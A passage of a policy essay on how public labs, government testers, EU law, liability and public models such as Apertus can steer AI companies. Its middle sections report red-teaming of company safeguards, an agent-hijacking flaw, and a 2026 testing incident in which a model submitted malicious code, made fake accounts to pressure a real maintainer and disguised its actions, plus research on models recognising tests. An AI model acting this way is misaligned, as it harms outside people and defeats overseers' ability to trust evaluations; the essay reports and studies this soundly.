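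In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2025) studied defence research using data on industries in OECD countries and firms in France. Defence budgets rise and fall with wars and elections, mostly for reasons unrelated to the prospects of a particular industry. So they predicted each industry's public research money from the national defence budget and the industry's usual share of it, then compared those predictions with what companies spent on research. A 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5 per cent.

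They also found that public research in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. A European lab that wants to steer AI needs this effect, because most of the companies it has to influence are American. A finance minister might object that taxpayers at home are helping foreign competitors.

These studies are strong, but there are good reasons to doubt that their results apply to AI safety. A drug company that builds on public research can patent the drug, prove to a regulator through trials that it works, and charge a high price. The trials also give doctors evidence of quality they could not get by looking at the pill. A hospital buying an AI model usually lacks such evidence, so it has little reason to pay more for a safer one, and the developer gains little by using a better method. In defence, the government is often the main customer, so it can pay for the research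 and then buy the result.

The two studies also measure how much companies invent or spend, while steering depends on what kind of research they do. An extra billion euros of private AI research would count as a success in a study like that of Moretti and colleagues even if companies spent it all on making models more capable. The evidence supports the view that public research can have large effects on industry, but it provides much less information about whether companies would take up the parts that are burdensome to adopt.

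### Researchers who change employers

Companies get some knowledge from public research through the people they hire. According to deBlanc-Knowles and Pan, American industry depends on universities for talent as well as ideas, and techniques behind today's AI, including deep learning, came from federally funded academic labs.

 The authors of DPO are a good example. Of the three lead authors, Eric Mitchell later joined OpenAI and Archit Sharma joined Google DeepMind.

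When a published method stalls because it doesn't fit a company's secret training system, hiring its inventor may be the quickest remedy. As an employee, she can see the system, and she already knows the practical details that rarely make it into a paper, so she can adapt the method to fit. She can also argue for it in meetings that outside researchers don't attend.

How much this steers AI development is harder to judge. Many of these researchers would have joined a frontier lab whatever they had studied, so the effect depends on whether a public lab gave them different skills or priorities. After they move, the company decides what they work on and how much they can publish. Public labs often cannot match the salaries that draw them away. A lab that trains fifty safety specialists and loses forty may have done more for commercial AI than its publications suggest, but it will struggle to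 finish its own programmes.

People also move from commercial labs to public ones. The UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical employees, including senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They know roughly what a commercial training system looks like and why a company might turn a method down. A public lab needs this knowledge to choose projects that companies could adopt.

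An employee who brings a good idea into a company does not decide whether the company uses it. Aaronson was a professor at the University of Texas when he went to work at OpenAI, where he sketched his watermark. OpenAI had a working prototype and evidence of public support, but it waited about four years, until European law required it to mark its AI-generated text.

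## Government testing, standards and legal duties

Besides publishing research, governments can have their own experts test a company's model and tell the developer what to fix. They can later require by law the precautions that have proved effective. Britain and the United States have the most experience with testing, while the EU has gone furthest in making good practice a legal duty.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which both began as "AI Safety Institutes", lead government testing. They are best known for testing companies' models before public release, although some of their useful findings have come after release.

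### From access to repair

Testing begins with an access agreement. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the American institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST said the institute planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

The value of an agreement depends on how much access the company gives testers. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models with some of the usual restrictions removed, internal policy documents, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that watch for misuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Criminals have none of these advantages, so AISI had a good chance of finding weaknesses first. For the same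 reason, a successful attack in such a test doesn't prove that a criminal could have done the same.

The testers then try to get dangerous help from the model or to break into the product around it. Between May and August 2025, AISI repeatedly attacked prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI strengthened the prototypes in response, and AISI attacked them again. Staff from the two organisations met about once a week.

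Findings go to the company in private, because publishing an unfixed weakness would help attackers. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports from AISI. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to changes in how the company enforced its rules, and others to more training for its classifiers, the models that detect forbidden requests. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and it set off many warnings while developing them.

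CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software for its user, led to the fastest repair. The American testers found two previously unknown security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let an attacker take over the agent's computer session and impersonate the user on other websites. They first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but after further work they built an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of being told. A tester with only a few days might well have stopped after concluding that the flaws could not be exploited.

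Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that blocks attempts to misuse its models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes findings that led to patches and better detection. One finding was serious enough for the company to restructure the whole safeguard. This is more valuable than a patch because a new design can stop a whole class of attacks, including some nobody has tried yet.

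The last step is publication. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and NIST (2025) referred readers to those accounts for the improvements that resulted from CAISI's work. The public therefore learned about the tests mainly from the companies the institutes had tested. Neither company mentioned any finding it had decided not to fix.

Even so, these cases are better evidence of public influence than most published research offers, because each fix followed from a particular finding. It is harder to tell how much sooner the institutes got the flaws fixed, because OpenAI's safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, which might have exposed some of the same weaknesses later. But fixing a security flaw even a few weeks sooner can matter a great deal when millions of people are already using the product.

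Governments also know some things that companies cannot lawfully learn. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier that detects dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Anthropic deployed it on Claude's traffic and planned to share the approach with other developers through an industry body. A company could hardly have done this work alone, however much it spent, so the government deserves much of the credit.

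Nearly all of these repairs were to filters, monitors and product settings, which companies can change quickly because they are outside the model and don't require retraining it. It is much less clear that government testers have changed how companies train the model itself.

### Inspect and the effect of a shared test

A test has more influence if many developers can run it. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, which anyone may use and modify for free. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks, such as a hundred programming problems. The solver controls how the model attempts them, including which tools it can use and how many tries it gets. The scorer determines whether each attempt succeeded. A model with better tools or more tries can score far higher, so two companies that both report 60 per cent may have measured quite different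 things. Inspect records each step, so another researcher can check how a model reached its score.

Anthropic built Petri, its free tool for auditing models' behaviour, on top of Inspect. Google DeepMind has published some of its tests of dangerous capabilities in Inspect's format, and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research also use it. Companies adopt Inspect easily because it saves engineering work and doesn't oblige them to change any model.

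A shared test can still change what those engineers work on. When each company designs its own test, it can easily dismiss a bad result. When several companies run the same test, executives can see, for example, that a rival's agents obey malicious instructions half as often as their own, and the safety team has a score to improve. But a shared test changes how AI is developed only if it measures something companies would otherwise neglect. Ren and colleagues found that some popular alignment tests mostly track general capability, which companies already work to improve.

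Companies may train to the test. OpenAI improved its monitoring partly by measuring it against a set of attacks that AISI had found. That was sensible, but a score on known attacks can exaggerate progress. Suppose a monitor misses 40 of 100 known attacks, and after more training it misses only 4. On 100 new attacks of similar difficulty, it might still miss 25. The company could advertise a 90 per cent fall in misses, when the fall on new attacks was just over a third.

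An institute can guard against this by keeping some of its tasks secret. But outsiders cannot check a secret test, and trustworthy AI is supposed to come with evidence that others can check. A reasonable compromise would be to use each set of tasks in secret for about a year, then publish it with the results and write a new one. That would require permanent staff and steady funding, since models improve quickly and old tests soon become too easy.

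A good score also covers only what the test measures. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside test of whether attackers can hijack a model with hidden instructions. In July 2026 the same model carried out an attack itself, which is a behavior that test did not measure.

### The July 2026 test

AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated computer networks. In each run, it gave an AI agent a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of the exercise in nine of its 43 runs.

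In the worst run, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. After someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it seems to have done so because deception looked like a way to finish the task.

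AISI had made several mistakes. It gave the agents open access to the internet so that they could download tools, and didn't foresee that they would use it to approach real people. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also misbehaved in runs without this fault. Worst of all, AISI had no system designed to monitor the runs as they happened. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic. It stopped the tests within an hour.

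Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You just don't test without monitoring." In the same article, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research called the experiment reasonable and approved of AISI's decision to disclose it, but agreed that proper monitoring should have been running from the start.

Private testers had made similar mistakes. Anthropic found four incidents in which an outside partner running tests told Claude that it was offline and then accidentally connected it to the internet. Public ownership was therefore not the cause of the problem, but because AISI asks companies for privileged access to dangerous models, it needs to be at least as careful as they are. It has since stopped granting internet access by default, and has begun adding real-time monitoring and checking its earlier tests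 for similar behaviour it might have missed.

In a follow-up investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started with the agent's summary of its work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let Mythos 5 continue. This time, AISI's own version of Petri simulated the results of the agent's commands, so nothing reached the internet. The AISI team also asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

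With about four added pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16 pieces, it attacked in every observed run. With an explicit instruction not to attack also added, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested showed a similar but smaller gap between answers and actions. A model's answers to questions about right and wrong may therefore be a poor guide to how it acts during a long, difficult task.

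Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 better aligned than other developers' models, while warning that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. In AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 took such actions more often than any other model, including OpenAI's. The two results don't strictly conflict, because AISI built its experiments around one kind of incident. But a hospital or bank that had seen only Anthropic's comparison would have had a more favorable impression of the model.

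Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the problem arose because training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks, and so favoured reasoning that reached whatever conclusion let it continue. They could not confirm this because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. A company can fix some security flaws in a product within a day, but to fix a fault that comes from training, it may have to change what training rewards. Outside testers cannot make that change or easily check it.

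### Models that recognise a test

The team then built 100 simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Six sometimes tried to attack people or organisations outside the task. Anthropic's newer models did so less often or never, which could mean the company had fixed the problem.

But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that researchers were testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would score very well here but might still attack a real maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot separate better alignment from better recognition of tests.

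AISI found the same problem in separate work on whether models would sabotage safety research. All the models it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when it asked them to. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not always write down that it knew it was being tested.

This affects good and bad results differently. If a model attacks during a test, the developer has a fault to investigate, even if the model called the situation a simulation. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. But good behavior is reassuring only if the test was realistic enough to pass for ordinary work. Government testers are therefore better at finding danger than at certifying safety, although politicians and buyers probably want certification most.

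### What testers cannot require

AISI says it works with companies to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. AISI and CAISI usually cannot stop a release, and a company that dislikes their findings can offer less access next time, which gives both institutes some reason to be tactful in public.

A company also controls the timing of tests. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped it understand how the system worked, but its testers attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. OpenAI limited the damage by fixing the product quickly, but the vulnerable version was in use until then.

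Pre-release testing has another gap if companies keep their strongest models for internal use, which Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were considering. An agreement based on releases might not cover those models. AISI concluded from the July incident that agents could cause harm from inside research environments, long before customers can use them.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August 2026, so it has had little practice using them. Ideally, it would combine its legal authority with technical experience like AISI's.

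### How a demonstration becomes a duty

Public research can also affect what the AI Act requires of developers. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This usually means the best practice currently available, and regulators or judges compare a developer's precautions with it. The duty can therefore become stricter as knowledge improves, without lawmakers amending the act.

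The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI defines "state of the art" more ambitiously, as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework and to using methods that are at least state of the art when they test their models and analyse how serious harm could arise.

This definition is helpful to a public lab. If the state of the art meant whatever the leading companies did, they could keep their duties light by all neglecting the same precaution. Under the code, published work from outside the industry can count as well. A precaution could go from a public lab to an obligation in five steps:

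1. The lab develops a precaution, such as a test for whether an agent hides its reasoning, and shows that it works on frontier models.
2. It publishes the method, the software and the cost, and other researchers repeat the work.
3. A testing institute or a willing company starts to use the method routinely, and a standards body writes it into a technical standard.
4. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, asks other developers whether they use the method or something equally good.
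5. A developer that uses neither has to justify its choice, and the Commission can fine it if its precautions fall short of the act.

Tests and risk analysis will probably get through these steps more easily than new training methods will. The code ties "state of the art" closely to evaluation, but it mostly calls for "appropriate" measures to reduce risk. It also lets companies use alternatives that work at least as well. This flexibility is sensible, since a public lab could be wrong about the best method, but it gives a determined company plenty of room to argue.

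Much also depends on who writes the standard in the third step. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company has helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards and existing frameworks into practical assessments. Company engineers know which requirements are feasible, and a standard written without them could easily be unworkable. But every company has an interest in a standard it already meets. Experts from a public lab could propose methods that no participating company uses yet.

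Publishing tests may also affect claims for compensation. A revised EU directive on defective products covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A producer can generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This is much harder to prove once a public lab has published a test that reveals the defect.

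### Radios on tugboats

American judges faced the question of lagging industry practice almost a century ago in *The T.J. Hooper*. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the weather, but neither tug had a working radio. The captains would probably have taken shelter if they had heard the warning.

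In 1932, a federal appeals court held a tug owner liable for not supplying radios, even though few tug owners did so at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade might have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. If an AI company defended itself by saying that none of its rivals used a certain precaution, this reasoning would be the obvious reply.

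The radios were an easy case because a suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. The government had also covered the larger expense of preparing forecasts and broadcasting them twice a day, so a tug owner only had to buy a receiver. A public lab could similarly pay for the research and large-scale testing, so that a developer would only have to install the result.

Hand later put his reasoning into a formula, in a 1947 case about another barge. Someone is negligent for leaving out a precaution if:

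B < P × L

B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss from the accident. Suppose a monitor for AI agents costs 2 million euros a year, and without it there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident costing 500 million. P × L is then 5 million, so a careful company would install the monitor. This assumes that the monitor prevents every accident. If it prevents only a third of them, the expected saving falls to about 1.7 million, and the company can reasonably leave it out.

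The loss in this formula includes harm to outsiders. In the earlier example of protecting AI agents from malicious instructions, if courts made the company pay for outsiders' losses, its benefit from the prototype would rise from 30 to 90 million euros. The prototype costs 50 million, so the company would then have good reason to adopt it.

AI developers have a strong objection to the comparison with radios. A tug owner in 1928 could buy a set that already worked on other boats. An AI safety method may have worked only on a model with a few billion weights, and may make a commercial product noticeably slower. If a court required it too soon, companies would have to spend money on a precaution that might fail on a larger model, which would delay work on better methods. A method should become a legal duty only after someone has shown, on frontier models, that it works and what it costs.

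Public labs seldom have access to frontier models, but AISI and CAISI sometimes do. In the 2025 collaborations, they used this access to attack the companies' safeguards. With the companies' consent, they could use similar access to test a method from a public lab and publish its effectiveness and cost. They would have to design these trials carefully, because a method that works only when the model detects signs of a test would be a poor basis for a legal duty.

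Courts may soon have a suitable case. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The claimants rely on a Californian law against unauthorised computer access and argue that OpenAI cannot use its agents' autonomy as an excuse. Whether the company should have used a particular precaution is a separate question, but future claims could easily raise both.

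### The White House accord

The American federal government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to legal duties. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a four-point accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to keep models from breaking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to reviews by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

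Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each AI company has until 31 December to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review their compliance. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish their work.

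Even a voluntary accord could affect what courts expect. If all six companies hire auditors and closely monitor their internal models, a seventh developer that does neither will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. Judges pay attention when most of an industry takes a useful precaution, not only when an industry does too little, as in the T.J. Hooper case.

It is much less clear what public expertise the accord will draw on. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies, and intelligence agencies know a lot about hacking. But none of the dated commitments gives a role to CAISI, the part of the federal government with the most experience of testing these companies' models. OpenAI, one of the signatories, has called for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and to strengthen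 CAISI for that purpose, arguing that no single state could fully match its expertise and access.

CAISI's help would be useful because AI auditors have no equivalent of the accounting rules that financial auditors apply. Companies choose and pay their auditors in both fields, but financial auditors can check the accounts against rules that the company did not write. CAISI could give AI auditors common tests, keep some of the tasks secret, and require the same method for all six companies. Without common tests or something similar, auditors in early 2027 will have little to judge a company against except the standards it has written for itself.

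## Public models as competitors, and governments as customers

A public lab could also influence companies by offering their customers an alternative. Juijn and colleagues expect a CERN for AI to exceed the AI Act's transparency requirements. They think this would speed up AI adoption, particularly in public bodies that now hesitate because of legal and privacy worries. Other developers would then face economic pressure to become more transparent too, which they call a "race to the top".

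In the earlier comparison with a safety method, a public model with 0.5 per cent of all use achieved little because no company copied it. A race to the top would remove that limit, since people who never used the public model would benefit from its effect on the others. For that to happen, four things have to be true:

- The public model is good enough for customers to switch to.
- Customers can see that it is more trustworthy.
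- They care enough about the difference to act on it.
- Companies can match it for less than they would lose by refusing.

Suppose a company earns 200 million euros a year from hospitals, schools and government offices. A public model could do the work for 40 per cent of these customers. Half of those can tell that it is more trustworthy, and a quarter of that half would switch. The company would lose 10 million euros a year (200 million × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25). If publishing its training data would cost it 30 million a year in lawsuits and lost secrets, it will let those customers go. Making the public model good enough for 80 per cent of customers would raise the loss only to 20 million. But if every customer who could see the difference switched, the company would lose 40 million even to the original model, more than the cost of publishing, and it would have to respond. These figures are invented,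 but they illustrate why a better public model may not be enough to make companies compete on trustworthiness.

### The public option

A public option is a service that a government offers alongside private ones, such as a public university or broadcaster. Customers can choose either, so private firms have to offer something comparable or lose business. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American policy group, applies this idea to AI in *The National Security Case for Public AI*. It argues that contractors would charge less and deliver on time more often if they knew the government could build its own systems. Public employees who built AI would also be better at judging what companies tried to sell them.

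Glenn Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers, wrote scathing notes on that paper. He finds it absurd to expect skilled AI staff to accept low pay for the sake of a mission. He also calls it intractable for a government to build frontier models in parallel with the largest companies, and asks how anyone could think such a frantic industry has too little competition.

Lockwood is right that companies compete fiercely on capability, but this competition has not made them more open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose the sources of their training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New indicators and newly added companies may explain part of the fall, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024,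 for example, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the compute and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

The index also provides a small test of the race to the top. IBM scored 95, the index's highest score ever, and disclosed six things that no other company did. If transparency spread through competition, IBM's rivals should have felt some pressure to follow. Yet Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all finished in the middle, with lower scores than the year before. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an especially bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one. The first condition probably explains much of this, because few people who want a frontier model would accept one of IBM's instead.

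The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which have lawyers and purchasing departments to read their suppliers' disclosures. This suggests that a public model would put more pressure on competitors in markets with professional buyers than in the market for consumer chatbots.

Even a good public option can backfire if it attracts the customers who demand the most from AI companies. The economist Albert Hirschman noticed in the 1960s that Nigeria's railways stayed bad despite competition from lorries. The customers who would have complained most had moved their goods to the roads, so the railway managers heard less criticism. A public model could similarly draw away the hospitals and newspapers that ask AI companies the most awkward questions. Those customers would be better off, but the companies' remaining customers would ask for less.

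A public competitor strong enough to threaten companies creates a different danger, which is that they could rush to keep up. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes an international, public-private frontier lab modelled on Airbus, which European governments created to compete with Boeing. Airbus did become a serious competitor, and is now the largest aerospace manufacturer in the world. But in 2011, when its fuel-efficient A320neo threatened to take one of Boeing's best customers, Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, an update of a 1960s design. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Investigators for the US House of Representatives later found that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Competition from Airbus had changed what Boeing built without making Boeing more careful. A public lab that competed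 mainly on capability could have the same effect on AI companies.

### Yardstick competition

A public model may be useful as a comparison even if hardly anyone switches to it. Economists call a related idea yardstick competition. Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, considered regulators who set prices for monopolies without knowing how cheaply those firms could operate. If the regulator lets each firm charge whatever covers its costs, no firm has much reason to reduce them. Shleifer's solution is to base each firm's price on the costs of other, identical firms:

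pᵢ = average of cⱼ over every other firm j

Here pᵢ is the price that firm i may charge and cⱼ is the cost of another firm. Suppose three towns each have a water company that spends 10 euros on every unit it supplies. One company cuts its cost to 8 euros. Its price is set by the average cost of the other two, so it can still charge 10 and keep the 2 euros it saves. Each of the others may now charge only 9, the average of 8 and 10, and loses a euro per unit until it cuts its own cost. In equilibrium, every firm reduces its costs as far as is worthwhile for society, although the regulator never learns the best possible cost.

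AI regulators have a similar problem. A company may say that it cannot document its training data or respect publishers' wishes at a reasonable cost, and regulators have no good way to check. If a public lab does the same work and publishes what it spent, they can compare the company's claim with that figure.

However, the comparison works only if the firms are similar. A frontier lab could object that it uses far more data than a public lab, some of it under confidential licences. Shleifer's method can allow for differences between firms, but only those the regulator can observe. The regulator in his model also controls the price, so an inefficient firm automatically loses money. An AI company that compares badly with a public lab faces no penalty unless a law, a contract or its customers impose one.

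The yardstick may also leave out something important. Shleifer's example of a similar scheme was Medicare, the American health programme for older people, which had begun paying hospitals a fixed sum for each diagnosis. That gave hospitals a good reason to avoid waste, but also to send patients home sooner. Companies judged on whether they publish a document may likewise publish one that contains very little information.

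### Apertus

Switzerland has built a model that could serve either purpose. Researchers at EPFL and ETH Zurich, the country's two federal institutes of technology, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. They published the model's weights, training code, and intermediate versions, along with the scripts that reproduce its training data. Companies such as Meta and Alibaba have released the weights of some models without revealing the data used to train them.

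The larger of the two original models has 70 billion weights. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was the first fully open model trained at this scale, on 15 trillion tokens (short fragments of text) in 1,811 languages. About 40 per cent of the text was not in English.

The team took unusual care to exclude work that publishers did not want AI developers to use. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers not to collect certain pages. Most developers who respect these files check them only when they collect a page. But many publishers began blocking AI crawlers only after chatbots became popular, when older copies of their pages were already in widely used collections. Hernández-Cano and colleagues looked up the instructions in force in January 2025 and applied them to pages going back to 2013. If a newspaper had blocked AI crawlers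 in 2024, they removed its articles from 2015 as well.

This removed about 8 per cent of their English tokens and 4 per cent of those in other languages. The method has gaps, since it covered only the million English and the million non-English websites that contributed the most text, and it treated a missing file as permission. An article could also remain in the data as a copy on another site. Still, yardstick competition needs figures like the 8 per cent, because a company that calls it impossible to honour later objections now has to explain why a university team could do it.

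The Apertus team also used a training method that makes it harder for a model to repeat its sources word for word. Normally, a model learns from every token in a passage. The "Goldfish" method skips some tokens, about 2 per cent here, so the model never learns what comes next at those points and tends to diverge from the text when reciting it. The team tested this by planting passages from old books in the training data. Even when the model had seen a passage 128 times, the method effectively prevented verbatim recall. The team also replaced email addresses, bank account numbers and similar details with neutral markers.

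The team set out the model's intended values in the Swiss AI Charter. During post-training, it handled controversial subjects separately from ordinary ones and used the charter to judge the model's answers to them. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) reports that the charter is now called the Apertus Charter and that the latest version of the model follows it more closely. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish statements of how their models should behave, but the Apertus team publishes its training data and code as well, so outsiders can investigate how the developers tried to put the charter into practice.

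### Good enough to switch to?

Apertus is much weaker as a competitor. Ibrahim (2026), in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, quotes an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss AI company, who thinks the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched. In the Apertus team's own tests, the original 70-billion-weight model scored well below open-weight models of similar size, especially in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

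In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which can work with images, reason before it answers and handle documents four times as long as before. Artificialy noticed considerable progress but still rates it below other open-weight models for tasks in which an AI agent takes several steps on its own. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tried it in a chatbot that answers questions about the city. Liip found the answers more useful than before but less faithful to the sources than those of commercial models, and has not yet used Apertus for a client.

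In a small test described in Liip's *Apertus 1.5*, one person put the same 20 questions to several models, and the results were uneven. Apertus 1.5 scored 2 points when asked who the mayor was, while the old and inexpensive GPT-4o-mini scored 5. When asked in German to identify itself, Apertus 1.5 scored 6, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1. Twenty questions from one tester are not enough to rank the models, and some mistakes came from the software that finds documents for the chatbot to read. Still, a city official who saw Apertus 1.5's answer about the mayor might reasonably choose another supplier.

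Apertus is better suited to translation. The canton of Ticino has decided to use it for administrative documents, and its migration office benefits most because it handles confidential personal papers in many languages. Artificialy often prefers Apertus to other models for this kind of work. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs the model on local machines to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts (CSCS, 2026). Ticino and Bajour both value control over the data and can manage without the most powerful model.

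By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times from Hugging Face. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one engineer may download a model many times and never build anything with it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, told Ibrahim he knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 versions that other people had adapted. One of these is part of Singapore's SEA-LION project, which makes models for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers chose Apertus partly because they could find out exactly what was in the training data.

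On 17 September, the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to Lumo, its privacy-focused AI assistant, which could give the model a much larger audience. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, reports that tens of millions of users can select it, though it is too early to know how many will. Those who do can send the researchers anonymised comments on its answers. Commercial developers have had such feedback for years, but the Apertus team had never had any from real use on this scale. Proton's director of AI, Eamonn Maguire, said a European model "needs to be competitive so that people actually use it".

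Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, told CSCS that its aim was to provide trustworthy AI for others to build on, not to compete with private frontier models. The project never promised a race to the top, so it would be unfair to call it a failure because OpenAI has not changed its practices. But anyone who cites Apertus as evidence that openness spreads needs an example of a company that became more open because of it. Ibrahim found customers and researchers who had adopted the model, but no competitor that had changed its practices in response.

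### What made companies disclose more

The AI Act also requires developers to be open about training data. Since August 2025, companies that release a new general-purpose model in the EU have had to publish a summary of the data. Four months later, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful summary for the new models from OpenAI, Google or Mistral. By late March 2026, researchers could find summaries from only four providers, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). By then, Apertus had been available for more than six months.

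The Commission gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026. Five days later, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries and estimated that about 20 were still missing (AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). Large companies had ignored both the Swiss example and the legal duty while it was unenforced. The timing strongly suggests that the threat of fines led many of them to publish something.

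The summaries they published were often poor. The lab gave most of them a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the official template asks for them. Some documents were hard to find, and in others the company wrote that it "may" filter illegal material without saying whether it did. This is the Medicare problem again, as companies had much more incentive to produce a summary than to inform anyone.

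Apertus did not do especially well here either. AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gave its summary 54 per cent for transparency and 61 per cent for usefulness. The summary received full marks on public datasets and on how the team processed the data, but almost none on crawling, because it mentioned crawlers without explaining how the team had used them. These grades apply only to the summary, and the project's scripts and datasets reveal far more than any commercial summary does. Even so, a regulator who wants to use a public model as the standard for others will need that model's own documentation to be in order.

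### The genome race

The Human Genome Project is the best precedent for a public project that changed a private competitor. It began in 1990 and aimed to read the roughly three billion chemical "letters" of human DNA. The money came mainly from the American government and, in Britain, from the Wellcome Trust, a charity. In 1998 the scientist Craig Venter helped found Celera, a company that promised to do the job within three years and sell access to the results.

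The leaders of the public laboratories had already agreed, at a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, that each laboratory should automatically release any assembled stretch of DNA longer than about 1,000 letters, preferably within 24 hours. This rule was unusually strict, since scientists usually keep data until they have published a paper. Anyone could download the released sequences, including Celera.

The daily releases made it hard for anyone to claim private ownership of most of the genome, and they reduced the value of what Celera was selling. Celera let academics look at its data under restrictive terms and charged companies for fuller access. But whenever the public laboratories sequenced a gene that only Celera had held, researchers could get it without paying. By 2003 the public sequence covered nearly all of the genome, and Celera had turned toward developing drugs. In 2005 it stopped selling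 subscriptions and gave its sequence data to the public database.

Celera also influenced the public project, which brought forward its deadlines after the company appeared and concentrated on producing a rough draft first. A public lab that competes with a company in order to influence it may end up changing its own plans in response.

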